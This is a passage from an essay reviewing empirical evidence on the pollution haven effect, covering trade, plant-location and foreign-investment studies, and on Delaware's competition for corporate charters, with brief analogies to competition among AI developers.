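To get around these problems, Levinson and Taylor used an instrumental variable for abatement cost. It relies on the fact that American states set much of the country's environmental policy and that industries are spread unevenly among the states. Costs should rise faster for an industry concentrated in states that are becoming stricter than for one concentrated elsewhere.

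To build their instruments, they first chose features of a state that might affect how strict it is. One was income per person, since richer people tend to want a cleaner environment. The others were the amounts of 14 pollutants emitted there by other industries, on the reasoning that a state with more pollution has more cause to restrict it. They then averaged these features across states for each industry, weighting each state by its share of the industry's activity in 1977.

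For example, suppose an industry had 70% of its 1977 activity in Ohio and 30% in Georgia. If other industries' emissions rise from 100 to 120 units in Ohio and stay at 50 in Georgia, the industry's instrument rises from 85 to 99. The weights stay at the 1977 shares even if the industry later moves.

With the instruments, the estimate of *a* rose from 0.064 to 0.144 for Mexico and from 0.53 to 0.79 for Canada. A 1 percent rise in abatement cost was now associated with a rise in net imports of about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. For the average industry, this meant an extra $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, equal to about a tenth of the growth in trade volume over the period. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that pollution rules caused a tenth of the growth, because net imports also rise when exports fall, which reduces trade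 volume.

The implied effect is much bigger for the industries with the largest cost increases. In an earlier version of *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2004) emphasized the 20 hardest-hit industries, for which the implied rise in net imports was more than half of the growth in trade. In the published version, the figures for Mexico are an $82 million rise in net imports and $143 million of growth in trade. But only nine industries had cost increases of more than two percentage points, and Levinson and Taylor warn that an estimate based on average industries may not apply to extreme ones.

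These results are only as good as the instruments. A valid instrument must meet two conditions, and there are reasons for doubt about both.

The first condition is that the instruments predict abatement costs. Economists often check this with an F-statistic, which measures how strongly a group of variables predicts another, and treat a value below 10 as a warning. The value was 14.4 for Canada and 7.6 for Mexico. Levinson and Taylor's reasoning also implies that abatement costs should grow faster for industries in states where income or other industries' pollution is growing faster. Instead, costs tended to grow more slowly where income was growing fastest and, for the most part, where other industries' pollution was growing. Levinson and Taylor suggest that national rules may have forced the laxer states to catch up, or that the fast-growing southern states were also slow to tighten their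 standards. Many of the pollutants rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to interpret, but the instruments were probably not working quite as intended.

The second condition is that the instruments affect trade only through abatement costs. For this to hold, an industry's own fortunes must not change the rules in the states where it operates. If foreign competition hurt a state's largest industry and legislators loosened pollution limits to save it, the state's rules would be a result of trade as well as a cause of it. Levinson and Taylor assume that each industry is too small for this to happen. Where an industry made up more than 3% of a state's economy, they tried leaving that state out of the industry's instruments, and the estimated effect grew. They also left out states bordering Mexico when studying trade with Mexico, and states bordering Canada when studying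 trade with Canada, in case factories had moved there to trade.

This assumption conflicts with the third link of a race to the bottom, in which states loosen their rules when an industry starts losing business. If states regularly did this, these instruments would be invalid. Levinson and Taylor can therefore measure whether industry responds to rules only by assuming that rules don't respond to the troubles of any single industry.

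With 15 instruments for one effect, Levinson and Taylor could also run a Sargan test. If all the instruments affected trade only through abatement costs, they should be unrelated to the part of trade that the equation fails to explain. Every set of instruments they tried failed this test, which could mean that some instruments affect trade directly or that regulation has different effects in different industries. Dropping each instrument in turn changed the results very little. This gives some reassurance about any single instrument, but less about a flaw common to all of them, since they all depend on where industries were located in 1977.

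The direction of the effect was the same in every check Levinson and Taylor ran, including one that controlled for oil prices, because the period included an oil shock and both Mexico and Canada export oil. In every version, the estimated effect was larger with instruments than with fixed effects alone. The size of the effect was much less stable, with estimates across their main checks ranging from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada. It is reasonable to conclude that rising abatement costs increased net imports, and to treat the figure of a tenth as a rough guess.

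### Evidence from many countries

Economists use gravity models to study how regulation affects trade around the world, which a study of one country's imports can't show. These models start from the observation that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Researchers then test whether environmental rules explain any of the trade that size and distance don't.

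Grether, Mathys and de Melo (2012), in *Unravelling the worldwide pollution haven effect*, applied this approach to 48 countries and 79 industries in the late 1980s. They estimated how much pollution went into making each country's imports, rather than the imports' dollar value. Their main measure of stringency was how much lead a country allowed in gasoline, which averaged 0.24 grams per gallon in the richer countries and 0.58 in the poorer ones. They found that the difference in rules made rich countries' imports dirtier. But dirty industries also need a lot of machinery, and rich countries had an advantage in those industries because they had about nine times as much capital per worker. Both effects were small compared with other influences such as distance, because most trade was among rich countries.

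Comprehensive emissions data existed only for the United States, so Grether and colleagues assumed that a worker in a given industry produces the same pollution everywhere. They got similar results when they used actual figures for sulfur dioxide, the one pollutant with data from many countries. Their main estimates also come from a single period, so some of the objections to the early comparisons between American industries apply to them too.

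If strict rules push production out of some countries, production should rise in others. *Pollution Havens* (2022) looked for these increases and found that manufacturing value added is higher in places with good access to markets in countries with strict rules.

Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, re-examined the question using structural gravity, a more demanding version of the gravity model. Structural gravity accounts for how costly trade between two countries is compared with trading with other countries. Australia and New Zealand, for example, trade heavily with each other partly because both are far from other markets, which a simple gravity model would miss. Karlsson argued that several recent studies reporting a haven effect had used models with omissions of this kind.

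The data cover 31 countries from 1990 to 2006. Karlsson measured stringency with an OECD index that scores 15 kinds of environmental policy from 0 to 6. The variable of interest is the exporter's score divided by the importer's. The model has separate fixed effects for every exporter and every importer in each industry and year, and for every pair of countries in each industry. Karlsson added further controls one at a time, and the estimated effect changed as follows.

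| What the model covers | Change in exports when the exporter's relative stringency rises by 10% | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −0.2% | No |
| Five dirtiest industries | −0.5% | Yes |
| The same, with trade agreements | −0.5% | Yes |
| Adding sales within each country | −0.2% | No |
| Using every fourth year only | −0.6% | No |
| Adding the general growth of world trade | −1.1% | Yes |

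Karlsson considers the last estimate the most reliable, with good reason. Without domestic sales, the model misses producers switching between home and foreign customers. With domestic sales but no allowance for globalization, the estimate can mix the effect of stricter rules with the general rise in international trade, since rules tightened as trade grew over these years. The last estimate implies that if two countries started with equal rules and the exporter's became 68% stricter, its exports of dirty goods to the other would fall by about 7.5%. A similar OECD study by Tomasz Kozluk and Christina Timiliotis had put the figure at 4%. Still, the effect lost statistical significance when Karlsson added domestic sales and regained it only with the control for globalization, so a slightly different set of controls could lead to a different conclusion.

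The fixed effects make this model a demanding test, but they also limit what it can detect. Suppose that an exporter's score rises from 2 to 3. Its stringency rises from 200% to 300% of that of a customer country that scores 1, but only from 100% to 150% of that of one that scores 2. The model tests whether exports to the first customer fall more than exports to the second. If the stricter rules cut the exporter's sales by the same percentage everywhere, including at home, the fixed effect for that exporter and year would absorb the whole loss and the estimated effect would be zero. Finding no effect with this kind of model is therefore weak evidence that regulation doesn't matter.

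Karlsson also tested nine polluting industries separately. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 37% chance of at least one false positive, so Karlsson applied a stricter threshold. Only iron and steel, industrial chemicals, and other chemicals met it. In these industries, a 10% rise in relative stringency cut exports by about 1.4% on average. Earlier researchers had classed all three as relatively easy to move, which may explain why they met the threshold.

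Karlsson suggests that the older studies may have found no haven effects because none existed yet. Most of them used data from before 1990, when world trade was less open, and the effects may have emerged only as trade barriers fell. However, Levinson and Taylor found an effect in data from 1977 to 1986, in the same country where the early comparisons had found none, so at least some of the change in results must come from better methods. Separating the two explanations would require applying the same model to both periods, but the OECD index that Karlsson used begins in 1990.

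### An accepted effect and a doubtful hypothesis

Economists now broadly accept that the pollution haven effect exists. Duan and colleagues write that research has generally established the effect but has found no clear evidence for the pollution haven hypothesis, the claim that freer trade moves dirty industry to countries with weak rules. The effect is usually modest and easiest to find in the dirtiest industries. A 2014 review quoted by Karlsson called the influence of environmental rules on trade and investment negligible compared with other factors, which is compatible with a small but real effect.

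The 2025 results are evidence for the haven effect, because they show what happens when rules change. Karlsson describes them as support for the haven hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about what happens when trade becomes freer, which the results don't show.

Duan and colleagues used their model of world trade to find out why the pollution haven effect does not produce the outcome that the hypothesis predicts. They first removed every difference between countries except environmental rules. In this simplified world, cutting trade costs moved dirty industry to the lax countries, as the hypothesis predicts. They then restored the other differences one at a time. Differences in productivity offset this shift the most, followed by differences in trade costs. A country with weak pollution rules often also has less productive factories and higher shipping costs, and for most buyers these matter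 more than what the factories save on pollution controls.

The pollution haven effect matters more to the theory of races to the bottom than the pollution haven hypothesis does. A government has a reason to relax a pollution limit if it expects to win or save some business by doing so, even if it doesn't believe that globalization is moving the world's dirty industry to lax countries. The better trade studies suggest that this expectation is correct in a few industries. They can't show whether governments relax limits for this reason, because they treat each country's rules as given and measure only how trade responds.

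Trade figures also don't show how production moves. When American steel imports rise after pollution rules tighten, an American company may have closed a mill and built one abroad, or a foreign company may have expanded while its American rival shrank. A company has moved to escape the rules only in the first case, and distinguishing the two cases requires data on factories and investment.

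## Tests using factory location and foreign investment

Researchers use records of individual plants and of foreign investment to find out where companies put their factories. The most convincing studies rely on American air pollution law, which applied different rules to similar factories depending on their county.

### How the Clean Air Act created a comparison

Until 1970 the federal government left the regulation of air pollution mostly to the states, and few were strict. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for carbon monoxide, ozone, sulfur dioxide and particulates such as soot. Each year, every county either meets or fails the limit for each pollutant. If a county fails the ozone limit, its factories that emit the ingredients of ozone face stricter rules.

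After further amendments in 1977, a new polluting plant in a county that failed to meet the limit had to install the cleanest equipment in existence, whatever the cost, and sometimes had to pay another plant to cut its emissions. Existing plants there often had to add controls. In a county that met the limit, a large new plant could negotiate over its equipment with officials who took cost into account, while small new plants and existing plants faced no equipment rules.

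Comparing counties that fail the limits with counties that meet them would be misleading, because counties often fail due to the same advantages that attract factories. But counties change status, so researchers can compare a county, or even a single plant, with itself under both sets of rules. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, counted 945 counties that failed at least one limit between 1972 and 1987, and only 21 of them kept the same status for all four pollutants throughout.

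Plants that don't emit the pollutant provide another check, because the stricter rules don't apply to them. Greenstone cites Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh and exceeded all four pollution limits during the recession of 1980–82. Polluting and clean manufacturers there both cut back. In a study of only the polluters, the recession's effects would have looked like effects of the rules.

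### Fewer openings and fewer jobs

*Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) used plant records from 1963 to 1992 to study how ozone rules affected the opening of new plants. It found that an area's failure to meet the ozone limit reduced openings in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. An earlier version, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (1997), reports the same range for industrial organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. The figures in that version are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of expected openings, which exaggerate large declines when read as percentages. The exact reductions are about 23% to 36%, which are still large.

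The timing of the decline is good evidence that the rules caused it. Regulators had few staff and started with the biggest polluters. In industrial organic chemicals, openings by companies with several plants, which tend to be large, fell in failing counties in 1972–77. Openings by single-plant companies did not fall there until 1977–82. Becker and Henderson also had data on plastic resins, which they had requested before learning that the industry was not a major source of the relevant emissions. The ozone rules had no effect on openings in that industry.

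Counting plant openings may exaggerate how much production the failing counties lost. In the 1997 version, new plants in failing counties started out 50% to 100% larger than new plants elsewhere, probably because companies preferred to negotiate with regulators once rather than at every expansion. The difference disappeared by the time plants were more than ten years old.

Greenstone looked at existing plants as well as new ones, using 1.75 million observations from five censuses of manufacturing between 1967 and 1987. The model has fixed effects for each plant and for each industry and county in each period, so it controls for a plant's usual growth rate, a downturn in an industry such as steel, and a local recession. It can't control for something that hurt only the polluting industries in failing counties while those counties were failing.

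According to the main estimates, failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties that met the limits. The jobs figure is 3.4% of average manufacturing employment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 118,000 to 1,065,000, and the intervals for capital and output include zero.

Greenstone calculated the jobs figure by multiplying each estimated effect by the number of people working in the affected plants, then adding the results for the three five-year periods after 1972. The table shows this calculation for Greenstone's main estimates and for the estimates without plant fixed effects.

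| Pollutant | Five-year effect on jobs, main estimate | Jobs lost | Effect without plant fixed effects | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | −16.3% | 119,000 | −8.6% | 63,000 |
| Ozone | −4.9% | 423,000 | −1.1% | 95,000 |
| Sulfur dioxide | +0.1% | gain of 1,000 | +0.3% | gain of 2,000 |
| Particulates | −2.4% | 50,000 | −2.0% | 42,000 |
| Total | | about 590,000 | | about 200,000 |

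The well-known total depends heavily on the choice to include plant fixed effects. Most of the total comes from ozone, where a small percentage applies to millions of workers, and the ozone effect is statistically significant only with those fixed effects. Greenstone had a reason to include them, since failing counties may offer advantages that help polluting plants grow, which would hide some of the harm regulation does to them. But a statistical test could not rule out that the plant fixed effects added nothing to the model. The carbon monoxide result is much more robust, as it was negative and significant with or without them.

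Greenstone also checked whether earlier growth could explain the result. Rapid growth among polluting plants can push a county over a pollution limit, and such growth often slows afterward even without regulation. Controlling for growth in the previous period made little difference to the jobs estimates.

### When jobs move to the control group

A county's job losses relative to other counties can differ from the country's job losses. If a factory leaves a failing county for one that meets the limit, the first county loses jobs and the second gains them, so the gap between them widens by twice the number of jobs that moved. In the invented example below, each county would have had 100 jobs without the stricter rules, and the failing county loses ten.

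| Where the ten jobs go | Failing county | County that meets the limit | Estimated loss | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disappear or go abroad | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Five move to the other county, five disappear | 90 | 105 | 15 | 5 |
| All move to the other county | 90 | 110 | 20 | 0 |

Greenstone warns that this double counting could exaggerate the failing counties' losses by up to a factor of two. At the full factor of two, those counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs rather than 590,000, and the country as a whole would have lost none.

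The exaggeration can be greater still when the control group is smaller than the regulated group, because the estimates are percentages. Suppose that failing counties have 300 jobs, the others have 100, and ten jobs move. Employment falls by 3.3% in the failing counties and rises by 10% in the others. Applying the gap of 13.3% to 300 jobs gives an estimated loss of 40, four times the real one. This matters for ozone, since in 1977–82 the failing counties had about 4.2 million jobs in ozone-emitting industries and the others only 1.3 million. (A comparison between AI developers that a law covers and those it exempts would have the same weakness if customers switched from one group to the other.)

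Greenstone gives two reasons to doubt that all the lost jobs simply moved within the country. Counties changed status so often that a company could not count on escaping the rules by moving, and steel and paper mills are too expensive to abandon lightly. Comparing counties can also understate the job losses, because it misses any harm from the rules that large new plants faced in all counties, even those that met the limits.

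The double counting matters more to someone estimating the national cost of clean air than to a governor competing with the state next door. A job that moves across the state line is a loss to the state but not to the country. The studies therefore support the idea that places with strict rules lose business to their neighbors, though the loss may be much smaller than the headline figure.

### American companies abroad

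Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, tested whether the same law led companies to move production abroad. (FDI, or foreign direct investment, means owning and running operations abroad rather than just buying from foreign suppliers.) Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%.

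In the 2006 version of the study, Hanna matched 2,235 companies to their American plants. She measured a company's exposure to the rules in each industry as the share of its plants that were both in a polluting industry and in a failing county. For each percentage point increase in that share, the company's foreign assets in the industry rose by about 0.9% of the average. The 5.3% figure is the predicted effect of raising the share from zero to the sample average of 6%.

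Fixed effects again made a large difference. Without them, the estimate more than doubled, apparently because the kinds of companies with many regulated plants also tended to invest more abroad. Hanna still has to assume that, apart from the rules, operating in a failing county affects foreign investment in the same way for clean and polluting businesses.

The total increase was modest, at about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Large companies accounted for most of it, and they seem to have expanded where they already operated, since the rules didn't lead companies to invest in more countries. The American rules pushed some production abroad, but they didn't raise the share of the companies' foreign investment going to developing countries, where environmental rules are usually weakest.

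Hanna's estimate is too low as a guide to the effect of a uniform national rule, because companies could move to a less strict American county instead of going abroad. If every county had been equally strict, more companies might have left the country. These domestic moves also make Greenstone's estimate too high as a measure of national losses. Hanna's study excludes companies that never produced abroad during the study period, so its percentages probably overstate the response of American companies in general.

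### Weaker evidence from comparisons between industries

Before Hanna, economists usually studied foreign investment by comparing industries. In *Moving to Greener Pastures?*, Eskeland and Harrison (2003) used data from Côte d'Ivoire, Mexico, Morocco and Venezuela to look for signs that multinationals were moving in large numbers to developing countries to pollute. They found some evidence that foreign investors favored industries with high air pollution, but called it weak at best. Foreign-owned plants used significantly less energy than comparable local plants, and cleaner kinds of energy.

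Eskeland and Harrison then examined American investment abroad. It tended to go to industries with high abatement costs at home, but this pattern appeared in only some versions of the analysis. Like the early trade studies, the comparison assumes that nothing else about these industries affected whether they invested abroad, which is hard to believe. The study therefore provides no strong evidence for or against a haven effect.

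Chung (2012), in *Environmental Regulation and the Pattern of Outward FDI*, shows how easily such an analysis can miss an effect. Using data on South Korean investment in 120 narrowly defined industries, Chung found that polluting industries favored countries with laxer rules more than clean industries did. The result disappeared when Chung grouped the industries into broader categories, or left out differences in capital, which pull polluting industries towards richer countries with stricter rules.

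Companies may also respond more to strict rules at home than to lax rules abroad. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs, 2018) found that multinationals from countries with strict environmental policies emitted their carbon dioxide in countries with weaker ones, but mainly because their home countries had tightened their rules. If that is right, a lax country would gain little by loosening its rules further, while a strict country would have a reason to hesitate before tightening its own. That would encourage regulatory chill more than a race to the bottom.

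### Foreign investors choosing between states

Studies of foreign investment in the United States can compare states, which are more alike than countries are. In *Environmental Compliance Costs and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows to U.S. States*, Keller and Levinson (2002) measured each state's pollution abatement costs from 1977 to 1994, adjusting for its mix of industries. They found that higher costs slightly deterred foreign investment in the most polluting industries, but they found no large or widespread effect.

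Millimet and Roy (2016), in *Empirical Tests of the Pollution Haven Hypothesis When Environmental Regulation Is Endogenous*, reanalyzed these data because they thought fixed effects left two problems unsolved. One is that investment can itself affect regulation (endogeneity). For example, a state full of new factories may tighten its rules because its air is getting worse. Strict rules and high investment then appear together, which hides any deterrent effect. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, but Millimet and Roy doubted the instruments other economists had used, such as a state's income or level of corruption. These may affect a state's regulations, but they could easily affect investors directly too.

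The other problem is that investors choose between states, so investment in Ohio may depend on conditions in Indiana. Millimet and Roy therefore added a spatial lag for each characteristic in their model, meaning the average of that characteristic among a state's neighbors.

They used two methods that exploit differences in how predictable regulation is, instead of looking for a better instrument. An invented example shows the idea behind one of them, by the economist Arthur Lewbel. Suppose some hidden influence, such as an industrial boom, raises both investment and strictness. In one group of states, strictness usually stays close to what income and other known characteristics would predict. In a second group, its departures from the prediction have four times the variance, a standard measure of spread. The hidden influence then explains a smaller part of the variation in the second group,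 so it distorts the results there only a quarter as much.

Now suppose that each extra point of strictness goes with 1% less investment in the predictable states and 2.5% less in the erratic ones. The distortion is four times as large in the predictable states, so the true effect can be the same in both groups only if the distortion is 2 percentage points in the predictable states and half a point in the erratic ones. Removing it gives a true effect of −3% in both. The method works only if the hidden influence creates the same covariance between regulation and investment in both groups. It gives the wrong answer if, for example, booms matter more in the erratic states.

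The other method, by Roger Klein and Francis Vella, also requires the size of the unexplained variation to differ between states, but assumes that the correlation, rather than the covariance, stays constant. Unlike correlation, covariance depends on how widely the two quantities vary, so the two assumptions will usually conflict. The methods gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither assumption is easy to check against observable facts about a state.

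Millimet and Roy found with both methods that a state's own strictness reduced foreign investment in polluting industries, especially when they measured investment by employment. The effect was significantly larger than in estimates that took regulation as given. But Chung found that correcting for this problem hardly changed the South Korean results, and that the choice of controls and industry categories mattered more. Economists therefore partly agree that stricter rules deter polluting investment, but they agree less on why so many earlier studies missed the effect.

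In a race, a state should gain investment when its neighbors' regulations become stricter. Neighbors' regulations had no clear effect on a state's investment, but this is weak evidence against a race because the estimates were imprecise and depend on which states count as neighbors. Kentucky's rules may not matter, for example, to a carmaker choosing between Tennessee and Mexico. In an earlier version, Millimet and Roy (2011) tried adjacent states and two sets of regional groupings, and noted that choosing the wrong neighbors would push the estimated effect towards zero.

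### What the design leaves out

Like the trade studies, the better of these studies show that businesses respond to rules, but not whether governments then weaken the rules. The Clean Air Act comparisons are convincing largely because Congress had taken away much of the states' power to do so. A state that lost a chemical plant because of the ozone rules could not simply exempt the next one. The EPA had to approve the state's plans, and could withhold highway money or halt the construction of new plants if the state didn't cooperate. States kept some freedom over inspections and fines, but a county's official status doesn't show how they used it.

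Changes in a county's status would also be a misleading record of how governments respond. When polluting plants close, the air gets cleaner, and the county may then meet the limit and qualify for looser rules. This would look like a race to the bottom even if no official had tried to compete for industry.

Millimet and Roy allow for states that adjust their rules in response to investment, but they treat this as a source of bias and design their methods to remove it. A study of races to the bottom would have to measure those adjustments.

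## Tests using share prices and where companies incorporate

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan 2023) explains that a listed company can switch states later if its board and shareholders approve, usually by merging with a subsidiary in the new state. Little else about the company changes, whereas a factory has to move to escape a strict pollution rule. If mobile businesses cause races to the bottom, corporate law is therefore a good place to look for one.

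Pacces (2026), in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, reports that 68% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Companies incorporated there pay Delaware an annual franchise tax, and Spotlight Delaware's *Why Should Delaware Care?* (2025) reports that taxes and fees from corporate filings bring in nearly a third of the state's revenue.

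In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that competition among states for companies had become a race to the bottom, with Delaware offering especially poor rules. Managers have a lot of influence over where a company incorporates, so a state can attract companies by favoring managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, making it harder for those companies to raise money. Managers would therefore have a reason to choose states that protect investors. Winter thought Delaware attracted the most companies because its law was good.

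The term "Delaware effect" has two meanings. Scholars of regulation use it for what Cary described, competition that pulls rules towards those of the most permissive jurisdiction. In corporate finance, it means the difference in value between Delaware companies and others, also called the Delaware premium. Most early tests measured this premium.

### Are Delaware companies worth more?

Economists usually compare companies' values using Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. A company with a market value of $150 million whose assets would cost $100 million to replace has a Q of 1.5. Replacement cost is hard to observe, so in practice researchers use the assets' value in the company's accounts. If two similar companies have different Qs, investors expect more from the one with the higher Q, and better law could be one reason.

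Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies had a Q about 5% higher than other companies between 1981 and 1996, after controlling for size, type of business and other characteristics. Supporters of state competition saw this as strong evidence for Winter's view. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, disagreed, partly because the premium was unstable. In Daines's results it was 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992. Delaware's law did not improve and deteriorate that quickly. Some of these swings may be statistical noise, since an estimate for a single year uses much less data than one for sixteen years.

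Noise is a less convincing explanation for the premium's later disappearance. Guhan Subramanian (2004) refined Daines's method and found a premium of 3% in 1991–93 and 2% in 1994–96, but none in any year from 1997 to 2001. Subramanian suggested that three cases in which Delaware companies fought off unwanted takeovers had persuaded investors that the state would let managers simply refuse a bid. Bebchuk and colleagues doubted this because Delaware's courts had largely established that right several years earlier.

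They also objected that companies choose their state. If incorporating in Delaware raised a company's value by 3% or 5%, it is hard to see why so many managers would pass it up. The companies that stayed away must have differed from the others, perhaps in the quality of their managers, and that difference could itself explain the premium, a problem economists call self-selection. Together, many of the characteristics that Daines controlled for explained only 13% of the variation in whether companies chose Delaware, so differences that nobody measured could have influenced the choice. For example, companies with ambitious managers may hire New York law firms, which then recommend Delaware. The law professor Robert Anderson later found that the choice of law firm around the time of a company's founding was one of the most important influences on where it incorporated.

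Self-selection can also make Delaware's law look worse than it is. In *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Edward Fox compared companies that have a controlling shareholder with companies that don't. Delaware companies without one were worth about 3% more than similar companies elsewhere, while those with one were worth about 4% less, although that estimate was imprecise and a premium of 2% was still possible. Delaware's courts may do little for investors in controlled companies. But controlling shareholders with poor reputations may also choose Delaware to reassure investors that its courts will restrain them. Controlled companies in Delaware would then be worth less on average even if its law protected investors well.

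Fixed effects can remove lasting differences of this kind. In *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta report a positive premium in 16 years of data that turned negative when they used fixed effects and added companies incorporated abroad. Because they made both changes, the reversal doesn't show how much of the original premium came from self-selection.

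### What happens to the share price when a company moves

An event study measures how share prices react to news. If the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement and a share that normally moves with the market rises by 3%, the share has an abnormal return of 2%. Researchers have used this method on companies that announced they would reincorporate in another state, usually Delaware.

Bebchuk and colleagues reviewed six such studies whose methods were reasonably reliable. The earliest and most influential, by Roberta Romano (1985), found an average abnormal return of 4.18% for 150 companies. Three others found gains of about 1%, and two found no significant effect. One of those two, by Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen, was the largest and most recent of the six, and found a change of −0.15% across 294 companies. The average of all six, weighted by the number of companies, is 1.2%,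 or 0.3% without Romano's study.

Even these small gains may have other causes, because companies rarely change their state of incorporation at random times. Of Romano's 150 companies, 63 were also pursuing mergers and acquisitions, which tend to raise share prices. Managers may also prefer to hold the shareholder vote when business is going well. Heron and Lewellen excluded companies that announced other big news at the same time, such as a higher dividend, which may be why they found no gain. They also found that prices fell when companies moved to protect themselves from takeovers and rose when companies moved to limit directors' legal liability, a difference that an average over all moves hides.

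Getting the date wrong can also distort the result. In Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, an analysis of recent moves, one company's shares fell 37% in reaction to its dilution of existing shares, but the fall at first appeared to be a reaction to news of its move. The company filed to change its state of incorporation three trading days later, when the price fell 2.6%. Correcting the date nearly halved the spread of the results, and there was no significant effect overall.

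### A premium is compatible with a race to the bottom

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that even if Delaware incorporation makes companies more valuable, this wouldn't show that competition among states is good for shareholders. As an invented example, suppose a typical company would be worth $100 million under the laws states would pass if companies couldn't choose among them. Competition could lead every state to favor managers, lowering the company's value to $90 million, or to protect investors, raising it to $110 million. In either case, incorporating in Delaware could add another 2% because of its expert judges and familiar law.

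| | Value in other states | Value in Delaware | Delaware premium | Delaware company's gain or loss from competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | $90 million | $91.8 million | 2% | −$8.2 million |
| Race to the top | $110 million | $112.2 million | 2% | +$12.2 million |

A comparison of Tobin's Q would find a 2% premium in both worlds. An event study would find a 2% gain when a company moved to Delaware, and shareholders would be right to vote for the move. Neither test can distinguish the two worlds, because both compare Delaware with states that competition has also affected. (In the same way, the most careful AI developer could have the highest share price while competition lowered safety standards at every developer.)

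The relevant comparison is with a world without competition, which nobody can observe, but other countries offer a hint. Britain's takeover code forbids managers to block a genuine bid unless shareholders agree, and Bebchuk and colleagues note that no American state had adopted such a rule despite having every opportunity to experiment. This evidence is only suggestive, because Britain differs from the United States in many other ways.

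### Which laws attract companies

Another approach looks at which laws companies choose. *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2003) focuses on laws that make hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, and the managers may lose their jobs. Event studies suggest that antitakeover laws often hurt shareholders. One study of forty such laws found that share prices fell by an average of 0.3%, and others found substantial falls after Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed unusually strong versions.

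Bebchuk and Cohen found that states with more antitakeover laws persuaded more local companies to incorporate there and attracted more from elsewhere, the opposite of what we would expect if investors punished bad law. They examined 6,530 listed companies outside the financial sector at the end of 1999. They estimated that states with all the standard antitakeover laws kept the incorporations of 49% of the companies headquartered there, and would have kept only 23% without those laws. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania went beyond the standard laws and did not detectably lose companies as a result, but they gained no additional companies either.

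This is evidence for Cary's view that states can profit by favoring managers, but the cause could run the other way, and data from a single year can't rule that out. A company incorporated in its home state has much more reason to lobby the legislature there for protection from takeovers than a neighbor incorporated in Delaware, because the home state's corporate law doesn't govern the neighbor. States that already had many home-incorporated companies might therefore have passed more antitakeover laws, even if the laws didn't persuade any company to stay. Supporters of state competition have argued that legislatures often passed these laws to save a particular local company.

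Other researchers have reached different conclusions from Bebchuk and Cohen. Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi found that companies tended to avoid states with strong antitakeover laws. Kahan points out that companies can block takeovers without such laws by using a "poison pill", a defense that makes an unwanted purchase prohibitively expensive. He also studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time, and found that antitakeover laws no longer mattered once he controlled for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law.

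### Do the other states compete?

Companies mostly choose between Delaware and their home state. Bebchuk and Cohen found that 33 states had each attracted fewer than ten companies from elsewhere. California had incorporated 273 of the 1,254 companies headquartered there, but only ten headquartered elsewhere.

Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2001 and 2002 that Delaware was the only state really competing. Most others charged a low, flat franchise tax, or taxed companies on the business they did in the state regardless of where they had incorporated. These states would have earned little from more incorporations, and none had built a specialist court to rival Delaware's Court of Chancery. If Kahan and Kamar were right, most states had no reason to respond when a company incorporated elsewhere, so there was no race.

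Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that other states weren't competing, but thought this was because they couldn't win. Delaware would quickly copy any improvement, and lawyers and investors would still know its law best. Kahan replies that about half of listed companies incorporate outside Delaware and often give its taxes as a reason, so a determined rival could attract some of them. In Kahan's view the main obstacles are political. Creating a court like Delaware's would require a constitutional amendment in most states, and plaintiffs' lawyers might oppose it because they value jury trials. If Kahan is right, the barrier could disappear when a state's politics change, whereas an economic barrier as strong as the one Bebchuk and Hamdani describe should last.

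Nevada is the main exception. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, which gave it a financial reason to attract companies. Michal Barzuza found that it competes for companies that want extremely lax law. By Kahan's account, it gets about 6–7% of companies that incorporate outside their home state. But companies can also move to Nevada to save money. *DExit*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes TripAdvisor as saying that it had paid about $250,725 a year in Delaware and would pay a $500 license fee in Nevada. Counting every move to Nevada as evidence of demand for lax law would therefore overstate that demand.

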